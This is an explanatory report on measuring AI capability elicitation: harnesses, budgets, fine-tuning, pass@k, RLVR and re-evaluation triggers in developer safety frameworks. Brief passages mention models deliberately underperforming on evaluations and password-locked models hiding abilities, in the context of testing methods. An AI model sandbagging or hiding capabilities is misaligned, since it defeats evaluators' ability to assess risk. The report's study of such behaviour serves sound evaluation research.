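Not every model does better with a larger token budget. In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), substantially more tokens made a negligible difference to one model on Cybench, a set of hacking problems. A tester may also be able to use a smaller budget. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, though it was still hard to predict which new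 tasks a model would solve with a full budget.

### Two Erdős problems or five?

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%, and the other four models solved none.

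Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with a pre-release version of Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, it solved five problems. The details are in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026):

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
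| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved only the first two in the official run. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so the official budget would have cut it off. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed, even with the larger budget. In total, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 to get five solutions, compared with about $20,000 for two in the official run.

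Epoch AI still reports Astra's score as 3%, because the extra attempts followed no fixed rules and some problems got more attempts than others. It also keeps outside solutions separate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), its results page for the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a collection of over 700 proofs from OpenAI. Those solutions are weak evidence about Astra's elicitation gap, because other systems or people may have produced them with unknown amounts of effort.

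Even the five solutions may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a proof and still fail to write it in Lean. An AI system's 18-page solution to an earlier Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines to formalise.

### Light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is less clear that it only brings out what a model could already do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes a test based on the model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can practically produce within finite sampling, search and training budgets. Fine-tuning counts as elicitation if it only makes those behaviours more reliable, and as capability creation if it expands that set.

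Suppose a model fixes a certain kind of bug in 2% of attempts, and a short round of fine-tuning raises this to 60%. Before fine-tuning, 100 attempts already had an 87% chance of producing at least one success, so the fix was accessible and the gain is elicitation. If the model had never found the fix in as many attempts as the tester could run, the same training would look more like the creation of a capability. The distinction depends on how many attempts are allowed, so the tester has to state that number.

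Fine-tuning can also teach a model to work with a particular harness. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, cite an experiment in which training raised a model's score by 22.6 points in OpenAI's Codex but by only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the harness made by the model's developer, which the model had presumably already learned to use. Such gains may not carry over to other harnesses. Liu and Han cite models that lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them out of the harness used in their fine-tuning.

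### The same test can suit a new version differently

The same prompts and harness may suit one version of a model better than the other, so running them in both January and June doesn't hold elicitation constant.

Li and colleagues ran the same 63 command-line tasks in different harnesses. Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of them in the OpenHands harness and 30% in PI. GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Each figure comes from a single run, so Astra's gain of seven tasks in PI could be chance, but Claude's loss of 17 is much less likely to be.

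Part of the explanation is how the harnesses respond to mistakes. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can leave the model waiting until the task ends, though Astra usually set its own limits. OpenHands stops a run when a model keeps repeating the same failed action, which ended 48 runs by another model, Kimi K3. An update that only taught Kimi to format that action correctly could produce a large gain in OpenHands and a smaller one in a harness that helps models recover.

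Liu and Han's results include a real update, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash. These are the numbers of hard tasks each version solved out of 45, with repeat runs listed separately:

| Harness | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 21, 23 | 24, 23 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 21, 20 |
| OpenCode | 19 | 27, 27 |

A tester would have measured no improvement with mini-SWE-agent but a gain of 18 percentage points with OpenCode. Chance may explain some of the difference, because there were only 45 tasks and the old version was run only once in OpenCode. V4.1-Flash also did about equally well in all three harnesses on the larger task set, so any advantage it gets from OpenCode may be limited to hard tasks.

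Capability changes would be easier to track in models that are less sensitive to the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven harnesses and found that stronger models were less sensitive under a lenient scoring rule, but not when only full marks counted.

### Fixed protocol or best effort?

A tester can use a fixed protocol, with the same harness, prompts and budget each time, or make the best effort available on each occasion. In this invented example, the coding assistant's best feasible score rises by 6 points, but the tester can't see that score directly:

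| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible score | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Fixed protocol | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Best effort | 52 | 65 | +13 |

With the fixed protocol, the elicitation gap grew from 10 points to 16, so the scores did not show the improvement. With best-effort elicitation, the gap shrank from 8 points to 1, which made the gain look more than twice as large as it was.

A fixed protocol can understate or overstate progress, depending on which version it suits. It tends to understate progress if the budget is small, because newer models can make better use of a larger budget. It can overstate progress if the developer trained the new version in the same harness that the tester uses.

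Comparing models by their best-effort scores usually overstates progress, because later testers know more about elicitation. The amount of effort can also differ. A company that hopes to show an improvement may spend weeks tuning its new model's harness without doing the same for the old model.

A developer deciding whether a system needs stronger safeguards today should care most about its best-effort score. A fixed protocol is a better starting point for judging whether an update changed the model, although separating the model's contribution from the harness's takes further experiments. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both its harnesses. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget, but they warn that comparable conditions don't guarantee full elicitation.

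The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to use the same prompting techniques for all the models they compare, vary the wording over several runs, and check whether low scores are due to refusals. A system might also underperform deliberately, so a low score is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

### Leaving room for later gains

Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training in the cases they studied, which means many more people can improve a model than can train one. They suggest that developers keep a "safety buffer" by applying safeguards before a model reaches the level of capability considered dangerous. For example, if a developer considers a 50% success rate on a hacking test dangerous and expects better elicitation to add up to 15 points before the next evaluation, it would strengthen its safeguards at 35%.

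Many developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they test for dangerous capabilities and how they will respond if they find them. They assess some new models only by comparing them with an older one. The Frontier Model Forum describes how a developer may treat a model as acceptably safe if it scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model already judged safe to release. This reasoning can fail if the tests suit the older model better, or if users later find a way to make the new one perform much better.

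Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, one of which is how a company allows for later enhancements. They argue that danger thresholds should include safety margins, and that better harnesses can make new safeguards necessary even if the model stays the same. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. (These scores reflect written commitments, and a company may do more in practice than it promises.)

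Developers have little basis for choosing the size of a buffer. Two settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so a 15-point buffer would have been too small. On HealthBench, a very large increase in the token budget would have used almost none of that buffer.

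## Telling a new capability from better elicitation

Suppose the coding assistant solves 40% of a set of hacking problems in January and 70% in June, and the company released a new model and a new harness in between. If most of the gain comes from the harness, the January model could have done much better with the right tools, so the January evaluation understated what it could do. If most of the gain comes from the new model, the January evaluation may have been accurate.

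To investigate whether a capability is new or just better elicited, testers with ordinary access to both versions of the model can run each in both harnesses or give each many attempts at the same problems. If they can also fine-tune the old version, they can measure how much training it needs to match the new one.

### Crossing models with harnesses

In a crossed comparison, the tester runs each version of the model in each harness, with the same problems and the same budget. Suppose these are the scores:

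| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| New model | 48 | 70 | +22 |
| Gain from the model | +8 | +15 | |

The total gain is 30 points, but the model's share depends on which change comes first. If the model changes first, the score goes from 40 to 48 and then to 70, so the model contributes 8 points and the harness 22. If the harness changes first, the score goes from 40 to 55 and then to 70, and each contributes 15. Averaging over the two orders gives 11.5 points to the model and 18.5 to the harness. (In game theory, this average is known as the Shapley value.)

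The new model gains 7 points more from the new harness than the old model does. These 7 points are the interaction, which appears only when both changes are present. The average splits them equally between model and harness, but that is just a convention, so a tester should also report the interaction separately. The new model might be better at using tools in general, or someone might just have tuned the new harness to suit it. Running both models in a third harness would help distinguish these explanations.

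The interaction is also harder to measure than the total gain because it combines the random errors of four scores. If each score came from a separate set of 100 problems, its standard error would be about 5 points and the interaction's would be about 10, so an interaction of 7 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 problems per score, the interaction's standard error would be about 3 points. Using the same problems for all four scores usually reduces it further. Liu and Han's results for two versions of DeepSeek's V4 Flash show a clear gain in one harness and none in another. This suggests a real interaction, but they had only 45 hard tasks.

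Now suppose the provider retires the old model before anyone has run it in the new harness. The tester has January's score of 40 and can still run the new model in both harnesses, which gives 48 and 70. If *x* is the missing score, the average shares are

model = ((48 − 40) + (70 − x)) / 2 = 39 − x/2

harness = 30 − model = x/2 − 9

| Missing score | Model's share | Harness's share |
|---|---|---|
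| 40 | 19 | 11 |
| 55 | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| 62 | 8 | 22 |

All three rows fit the remaining scores equally well, and the tester can't find out which is right by running the new model again. The tester could assume no interaction, which would make the missing score 62, but the split would then depend on that assumption. If nobody had run the new model in the old harness either, only the 40 and the 70 would be left, and the tester couldn't work out the split from those. Running the old model once in the new harness before its retirement date would avoid the problem.

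Even a complete table doesn't show that the model's 11.5 points are a new capability. The update changed the model's weights, but that may only have made it more reliable at something it could already do occasionally.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Testers can look for occasional successes with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

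pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. For larger values of *k*, testers usually draw more than *k* answers, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that *k* answers picked at random would include at least one correct answer. For example, if one of ten answers is correct, five picked at random include it half the time, so pass@5 is 50%.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, the old version of a model can solve 80, with a 10% chance of success per attempt on each. The new version can solve only 70, but with a 60% chance per attempt on each. Neither version ever solves its remaining problems.

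| Attempts per problem | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 42% |
| 8 | 46% | 70% |
| 20 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 80% | 70% |

The new version is much more reliable on most problems but can no longer solve ten that the old version could. A tester who allowed one attempt per problem would therefore correctly report a large improvement, while one who allowed 256 would correctly report a loss.

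One verified success by the old version shows that it could already solve a given problem. Failures are less conclusive. If the old version fails all 256 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 consecutive failures, which would cost $300,000 per problem at $10 an attempt.

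Sampling also requires a reliable way to check answers, and a software exploit is easier to check than a laboratory procedure. Extra attempts may reveal nothing if the model refuses the request every time.

### Basins, tails and barriers

In principle, a language model gives almost any sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it could produce almost anything. That is why Li and Liu, in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, limit a model's accessible support to what it can produce on a practical budget. They describe four situations:

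| Where the behaviour lies | What the model does before training | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Basin | Produces it in ordinary use | Make it more consistent |
| Tail | Produces it rarely, but often enough to appear in many attempts | Make it common |
| Behind a barrier | Almost never gets through the unlikely steps that lead to it | Change how the model searches for an answer |
| Unsupported | Cannot produce it | Supply new information, tools or examples |

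Training that acts on basins or tails counts as elicitation, because both are inside the accessible support. Training that gets a model past a barrier or supplies something it lacked counts as capability creation.

It is easy to mistake the amplification of a tail for creation because the gains can be so large. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to answer, receives a reward for good answers, and becomes more likely to give similar ones. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal solution, the new probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

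p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where p₀ is the answer's original probability, R is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer originally has a probability of one in 1,000, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so its probability rises to about 96%. With a stronger penalty, at β = 0.2, it would rise to only 13%. An answer that started at one in a trillion would stay extremely rare in both cases.

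Li and Liu argue that you can't tell whether a training method creates a capability from its name alone. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, can introduce new behaviours if a stronger system wrote the examples. Reinforcement learning can only amplify what the model already does in some cases. It is more likely to create something new when developers combine it with search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps, because these change which attempts the model makes.

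This position paper has no experiments and offers no single way to measure accessible support. Pass@k is a practical test for tails, but it can't distinguish a behaviour behind a barrier from one in a very long tail if neither appears in 256 attempts.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Developers train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer to a mathematics or programming problem. RLVR has greatly raised benchmark scores. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already reach.

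Researchers compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had between 7 and 32 billion weights. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, which contains science and mathematics problems, one original model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. On problems from the AIME competition, the original models could solve almost all of those that their trained versions could.

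A model can also reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In school mathematics, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. They found the same overall pattern in programming, where guesswork is very unlikely to pass all the automatic tests.

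They also measured how well the original model predicted the trained model's reasoning, and concluded that the original model could already produce such reasoning. This evidence is weak because it came from only two AIME problems. A predictable style also doesn't guarantee that the original model would reach the right answer in a realistic number of attempts, because a long solution can depend on a single unlikely step.

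Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed the original at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation can expand a model's abilities, while RLVR, as developers then used it, did not.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute the second conclusion. They agree that RLVR often lowers pass@k for large *k*, but argue that this can happen even if the model learns to solve some new problems. Training typically uses about eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it loses rare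 solutions to other problems.

(A single success may be lucky. A problem with a true success rate of 0.2% has a pass@256 of only 40%, so training on it could still help.)

To look for new abilities hidden by the falling total, Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and tracked the problems it had failed 256 times before training. The model learned to solve a sizeable share of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When they trained the model only on problems it had failed in eight out of eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Its pass@256 fell when they trained it on problems that it already solved more often.

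The training experiment is the stronger evidence. Some newly solved problems could be luck, because a model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts and could still solve it in the next 256. Running the original model a second time would show how many problems appear newly solvable by chance.

Longer training didn't reverse the decline. Chen and colleagues trained for 20 passes over the same set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the average single-attempt success rate on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This result doesn't show what longer training on new problems would do. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger RLVR runs would expand what models can solve, and suggested that interaction with an environment over many steps might help.

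Making existing skills more reliable can enable a model to do new tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that this is how RLVR produces new abilities. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises each step to 90%, the model completes the task in 12% of attempts, without having learned any new kind of step.

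The evidence so far suggests that RLVR on small open models mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, while adding some new ones and losing others. We can infer less from it about the largest commercial models, which may have had more varied training with tools. Outsiders can rarely test these models as they were before reinforcement learning, so they usually can't repeat the comparison.

For someone tracking updates, the total pass@k is less useful than knowing which problems changed. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that the original model solved and the trained one lost. It found that most of the benefit of its own training method came from preventing such losses. A tester can do the same for two snapshots of the coding assistant by sorting the problems into those both versions solve, those only the new one solves, and those only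 the old one solves. Problems that both solve but the new one solves more often are the best evidence of elicitation. Problems that only the new one solves are candidates for a new capability, which the tester can check by giving the old version more attempts at them.

### How much does the old model have to learn?

A tester who can fine-tune the old version can measure how much training it needs to match the new one. If ten examples are enough, the old version probably had most of the ability already, but if it needs thousands, the fine-tuning is probably teaching it something. Snell and colleagues also used fine-tuning, but to forecast when an ability would appear.

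Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure it in bits. A model's loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. A model that guesses between yes and no has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives the right answer a probability of 93% has a loss of about 0.1 bits. Excess description length, or EDL, is

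EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example *i* just before the model learns from it, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the average loss on fresh test examples after training.

The formula comes from the theory of data compression. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the answers to a list of questions. Both have a copy of the untrained model, and both train it on each answer once Bob receives it. The higher the probability the model gives an answer, the fewer bits Alice needs to send it. The first term is the total number of bits she sends. The second term is roughly how many bits she would need to send the same number of new answers if both started with the trained model. The difference is the amount of information the model has absorbed from the data that helps it on new questions.

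Suppose two models start with a loss of 1 bit per answer and end at 0.1 after training on 1,000 examples. Model A's loss drops to 0.1 after ten examples, while Model B's falls steadily over all 1,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss during training | 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 bits | 1,000 × 0.55 = 550 bits |
| Minus 1,000 × final test loss | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| EDL | 9 bits | 450 bits |

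The models score equally badly before training and equally well afterwards, so we couldn't tell them apart by their scores alone. But model B had to absorb 50 times as much information. Model A probably already had the ability and only had to learn what kind of answer was expected. Donoway and colleagues give the example of a model asked "What is 2 + 2?", which might answer "4" or "a simple addition problem". A single training example can show the model which kind of answer is right without teaching it any arithmetic.

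A low EDL doesn't always mean that the ability was already there. If the tester had stopped after 100 examples, A's EDL would still be 9 bits, but B's loss would have fallen only to 0.91, for an EDL of about 4.5 bits. B would have the lower figure because it had hardly learned anything. The tester should therefore compare the cost of reaching the same performance, or measure EDL with training sets of several sizes:

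| EDL per example | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.09 bits | 0.009 bits |
| Model B | 0.045 bits | 0.45 bits |

Donoway and colleagues propose using the trend in EDL per example as a signature. As the training set grows, EDL per example falls steadily if training elicits an existing ability, but may rise at first if training teaches a new one. One reason for the rise is that some tasks have many parts, and a model can't do them well until it has seen most of them. If a security task involves 20 equally common kinds of software flaw, it takes 72 random examples on average to see each kind at least once.

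A model may quickly learn to begin its replies with "The answer is", which can distort the result, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. A rule that saves 1 bit on 2% of questions adds only 0.02 bits per example, so a broad test set could miss a narrow dangerous ability. The result also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which should stay the same for both versions. So far, the method covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

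### Experiments on learning cost

Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments from a companion paper, which seems to be *Bits That Count*. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion weights, and a small model called TinyStories-1B, on tasks that included arithmetic and reasoning. EDL per example fell steadily in the cases they classed as elicitation and rose at first in those they classed as teaching. When they shuffled the answers so that there was nothing to learn, EDL dropped almost to zero, as it should.

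In their most useful experiment, the researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured how much information it needed to learn the target task. The amount fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from the one expected of teaching to the one expected of elicitation. Because the researchers had taught the related skill themselves, they knew the model had it. This is better evidence that EDL detects existing ability than a comparison of different models would be, since those could differ in many other ways.

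*Bits That Count* reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a single example can sometimes bring a model to a large share of its maximum performance. The paper reports the same patterns in reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.

Other researchers have counted trained weights instead of bits. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the gap between a model's original performance and its performance after full fine-tuning. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. If each weight takes 16 bits to store, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That leaves little room for a new skill, so the model probably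 already had most of what it needed.

The same training data can elicit an ability in one model but not in another. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out data fell. A model can get better at predicting the text of a solution without getting better at solving problems, so a tester should check the success rate as well as loss-based measures such as EDL.

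For the coding assistant, the developer could fine-tune the January snapshot on solved hacking problems until it matched the June version in the same harness. If this took only a few bits of information, the update had mostly made an existing ability easier to use. However, most of the evidence for this method comes from small models and short tasks, while hacking a network may take hundreds of steps. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) points out that fine-tuning doesn't reveal what a model could do with better tools or a better harness. Fine-tuning therefore complements the crossed comparison but can't replace it.

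### A matter of degree

None of these tests sharply separates elicitation from creation. The model that completes a 20-step task once in 27,000 attempts will almost certainly fail in 256, but has a 97% chance of at least one success in 100,000. Whether training created the ability or elicited it therefore depends on how many attempts count as practical. The amount of information needed to learn a task also varies continuously. Needing 9 bits suggests elicitation and needing 450 suggests teaching, but the theory gives no way to classify 60. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support depends on the model, the budget and the way testers sample and check answers.

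A risk assessor mainly needs to know how much it costs someone to obtain an ability, and the tests estimate that directly. Suppose the old version of a model wrote a working exploit once in 5,000 attempts, at $3 per attempt. A success would cost an attacker $15,000 on average. If the new version succeeds once in five attempts, the cost falls to $15. The case for stronger safeguards is the same whether the update "created" the ability or "elicited" it.

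Donoway and colleagues make a similar argument about fine-tuning. Someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out an ability that is latent in a model, but the barrier is higher and easier to predict if the model has to learn it.

These estimates of the effort needed to elicit a capability are upper limits, because a better method may turn up later. They also leave out some of the work an attacker would have to do. Ten training examples may be enough to elicit an ability to attack industrial control systems, but an attacker would still have to find or write ten good ones.

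The source of a gain still matters. If the new harness or a few bits of fine-tuning can bring the January model up to June's level, the January evaluation understated what the model could do. The developer should then check other products that use the old version, and it may also have missed abilities in other models it tested the same way. If the old version stays far behind despite many attempts and extensive fine-tuning, the developer has less reason to doubt the earlier evaluation.

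On the conditional account, a claim about capability includes a budget. A tester can avoid much of the dispute by reporting both versions' success rates at several budgets. "The new version succeeds in 60% of single attempts, up from 2%" is more informative than "the model has a new capability", and a reader can work out what the change means for someone who can make one attempt or a hundred.

### What outsiders can test

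| Test | Access needed | Can outsiders run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed comparison | Both snapshots and both harnesses | Yes, while the provider still offers the old snapshot |
| Repeated sampling | Both snapshots and a way to check answers | Yes, but it can be expensive |
| Comparison with the model before reinforcement learning | The original model | Usually only for open models |
| Learning cost | Fine-tuning, and the loss on each example | Yes for open models, seldom for closed ones |

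Outsiders can run the crossed comparison most easily on models they reach through an API, because they can supply the harness themselves. They can't do that in a chatbot app, where the provider controls the prompts and tools. They also need a way to request a particular snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall found that not every provider documents one.

Repeated sampling through an API can miss abilities that a model has learned to hide. To study this, researchers train models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password, so they know the ability is there. *The Elicitation Game* compared elicitation methods on models with hidden abilities and found that only fine-tuning revealed the hidden ability on a code-writing task. An outsider who saw no successes in several hundred attempts might therefore wrongly conclude that the old version lacked an ability.

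Some providers offer fine-tuning as a service. If the service reports the loss on each batch before training on it, users could roughly estimate a closed model's learning cost. Otherwise, only the developer can measure it. The developer can also keep old snapshots after withdrawing them from sale, so it could fill in the missing score in a crossed comparison years later.

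## When a detected change should lead to re-evaluation

Suppose a tester finds that the coding assistant solves more hacking problems in June than it did in January. The company could repeat its full safety evaluation, update its documentation or do nothing. If it decides only after seeing the result, it may be tempted to choose the easiest option, especially just before a launch. A re-evaluation trigger is meant to prevent this. It is a condition, set in advance, under which the company must test the system again.

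### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall argue that current rules rely on vague terms such as "material change" and rarely connect them to anything measurable. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
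| Drift | Output fingerprints that move beyond a calibrated limit across many prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, inference budget or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The duties increase with the strength of the evidence. A new component might not affect what the system can do, and a changed fingerprint shows only that the outputs are different. The capability trigger also covers refusals, although they are behaviour rather than capability, because a system that stops refusing dangerous requests needs a new safety evaluation even if its capabilities haven't changed.

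One update can set off all three triggers. Suppose the company gives the assistant a debugger without changing its weights. The component trigger applies without any measurement, so the company logs the new tool. Whether the drift trigger applies depends on the prompts. Trivial prompts would probably produce the same answers as before, but a set that includes coding questions might show a shift, and the company would then update its documentation. The company also runs its hacking test with the debugger switched on, and the score rises from 30% to 48%. If the limit is 10 points, the company has to repeat the full evaluation.

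The 10-point limit is invented. Abraham and Bucknall call their own thresholds illustrative and don't try to settle which behaviours matter most or how much drift is too much.

The proposal also doesn't specify when the company must run the benchmarks. The company could log the debugger, skip the hacking test and never discover the 18-point gain. A simple remedy would be to require a short capability test after any component change likely to raise performance, such as a new tool or a larger thinking budget. Even then, none of the triggers would cover a better method that customers find, because the company hasn't changed anything.

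### Rules in force

Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" has legal consequences. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models add an indicative threshold based on the computing power used to modify a model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, this threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the surrounding system. Compute is easy to measure but does not reliably indicate ability, because fine-tuning that uses little compute can greatly improve a model, and adding a debugger may involve no training.

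Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice, which covers later changes more fully. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary summary, reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. A debugger could well count as a new integration.

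Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, commits Anthropic to a Risk Report every three to six months on all publicly deployed models. Between reports, Anthropic will publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It will also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research. Anthropic also promises either to maintain the safeguards described in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes to them.

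Read literally, the policy's triggers between Risk Reports apply only to new or riskier models, so Anthropic would not have to address a much better harness for an old public model until the next report. That report must include evaluation results for each model, but the policy doesn't explicitly require Anthropic to run the tests again.

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to measure the most dangerous capabilities "during each covered deployment". The framework combines tests quick enough for frequent releases with periodic, deeper tests that check the quick ones. This promise applies to an update only if the update counts as a covered deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

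The second framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time elicitation effort as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", because harnesses and techniques improve. The Preparedness Framework does the same, and adds that OpenAI monitors changes in elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations. Under the newer framework, when OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Such a condition could trigger re-evaluation if it were specific, for example that an outside harness raises the model's score on a hacking test above 40%. OpenAI chooses the conditions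 itself, with advice from an internal safety group and sometimes from outside experts.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Those reviews wouldn't catch a capability gain that appears after release.

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, say that the company's framework and those of its competitors focus on the period before deployment. They suggest that developers re-assess released models when new elicitation techniques emerge, and watch agent leaderboards, GitHub and social media for such techniques. This would cover methods that users discover, but a position paper doesn't commit Google DeepMind to anything.

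The table compares how the main rules would handle two gains that come from elicitation alone:

| Rule | The provider adds a tool | Users find a better method |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's compute threshold | Missed | Missed |
| Code of Practice, as Blockport describes OpenAI's duties | Caught if the tool increases risk | Considered within six months |
| Anthropic's policy | Considered in the next Risk Report | Considered in the next Risk Report |
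| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Depends on the recorded conditions | Depends on the recorded conditions |

None of these rules clearly requires a system to be retested soon after users find a better way to use it. Scheduled reviews are the most likely to catch the resulting gain in capability, but it could be months old by then.

Some people doubt that this gap matters much, because the underlying model still limits what better tools or longer thinking can achieve. Goemans and colleagues agree that many high-profile demonstrations of large gains from harnesses and tools used models at or near the frontier, but they argue that more people can now reach dangerous levels of ability even if the best models still set the upper limit. This argument is most persuasive for models that were already close to a danger threshold when the developer tested them. If a model scored 2% on the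 hacking test, there is less reason to repeat the full evaluation every time someone publishes a new harness.

Companies also have a lot of freedom in applying their own rules. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they assessed use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A numerical trigger would make violations easier to prove, which gives companies a reason not to set one.

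### What a missed change costs

Lowering the threshold for re-evaluation catches more real gains but also causes more unnecessary re-evaluations. In this invented example, a company makes 100 updates a year. Four of them raise the assistant's true score on a hacking test by 8 points, which is enough to matter, and the other 96 have no effect. The company screens every update with a short test that measures the change with a standard error of 3 points. Each unnecessary re-evaluation costs $50,000. The last two columns show the total yearly cost if missing a real gain costs $2 million more than catching it, and if it costs $200,000 more.

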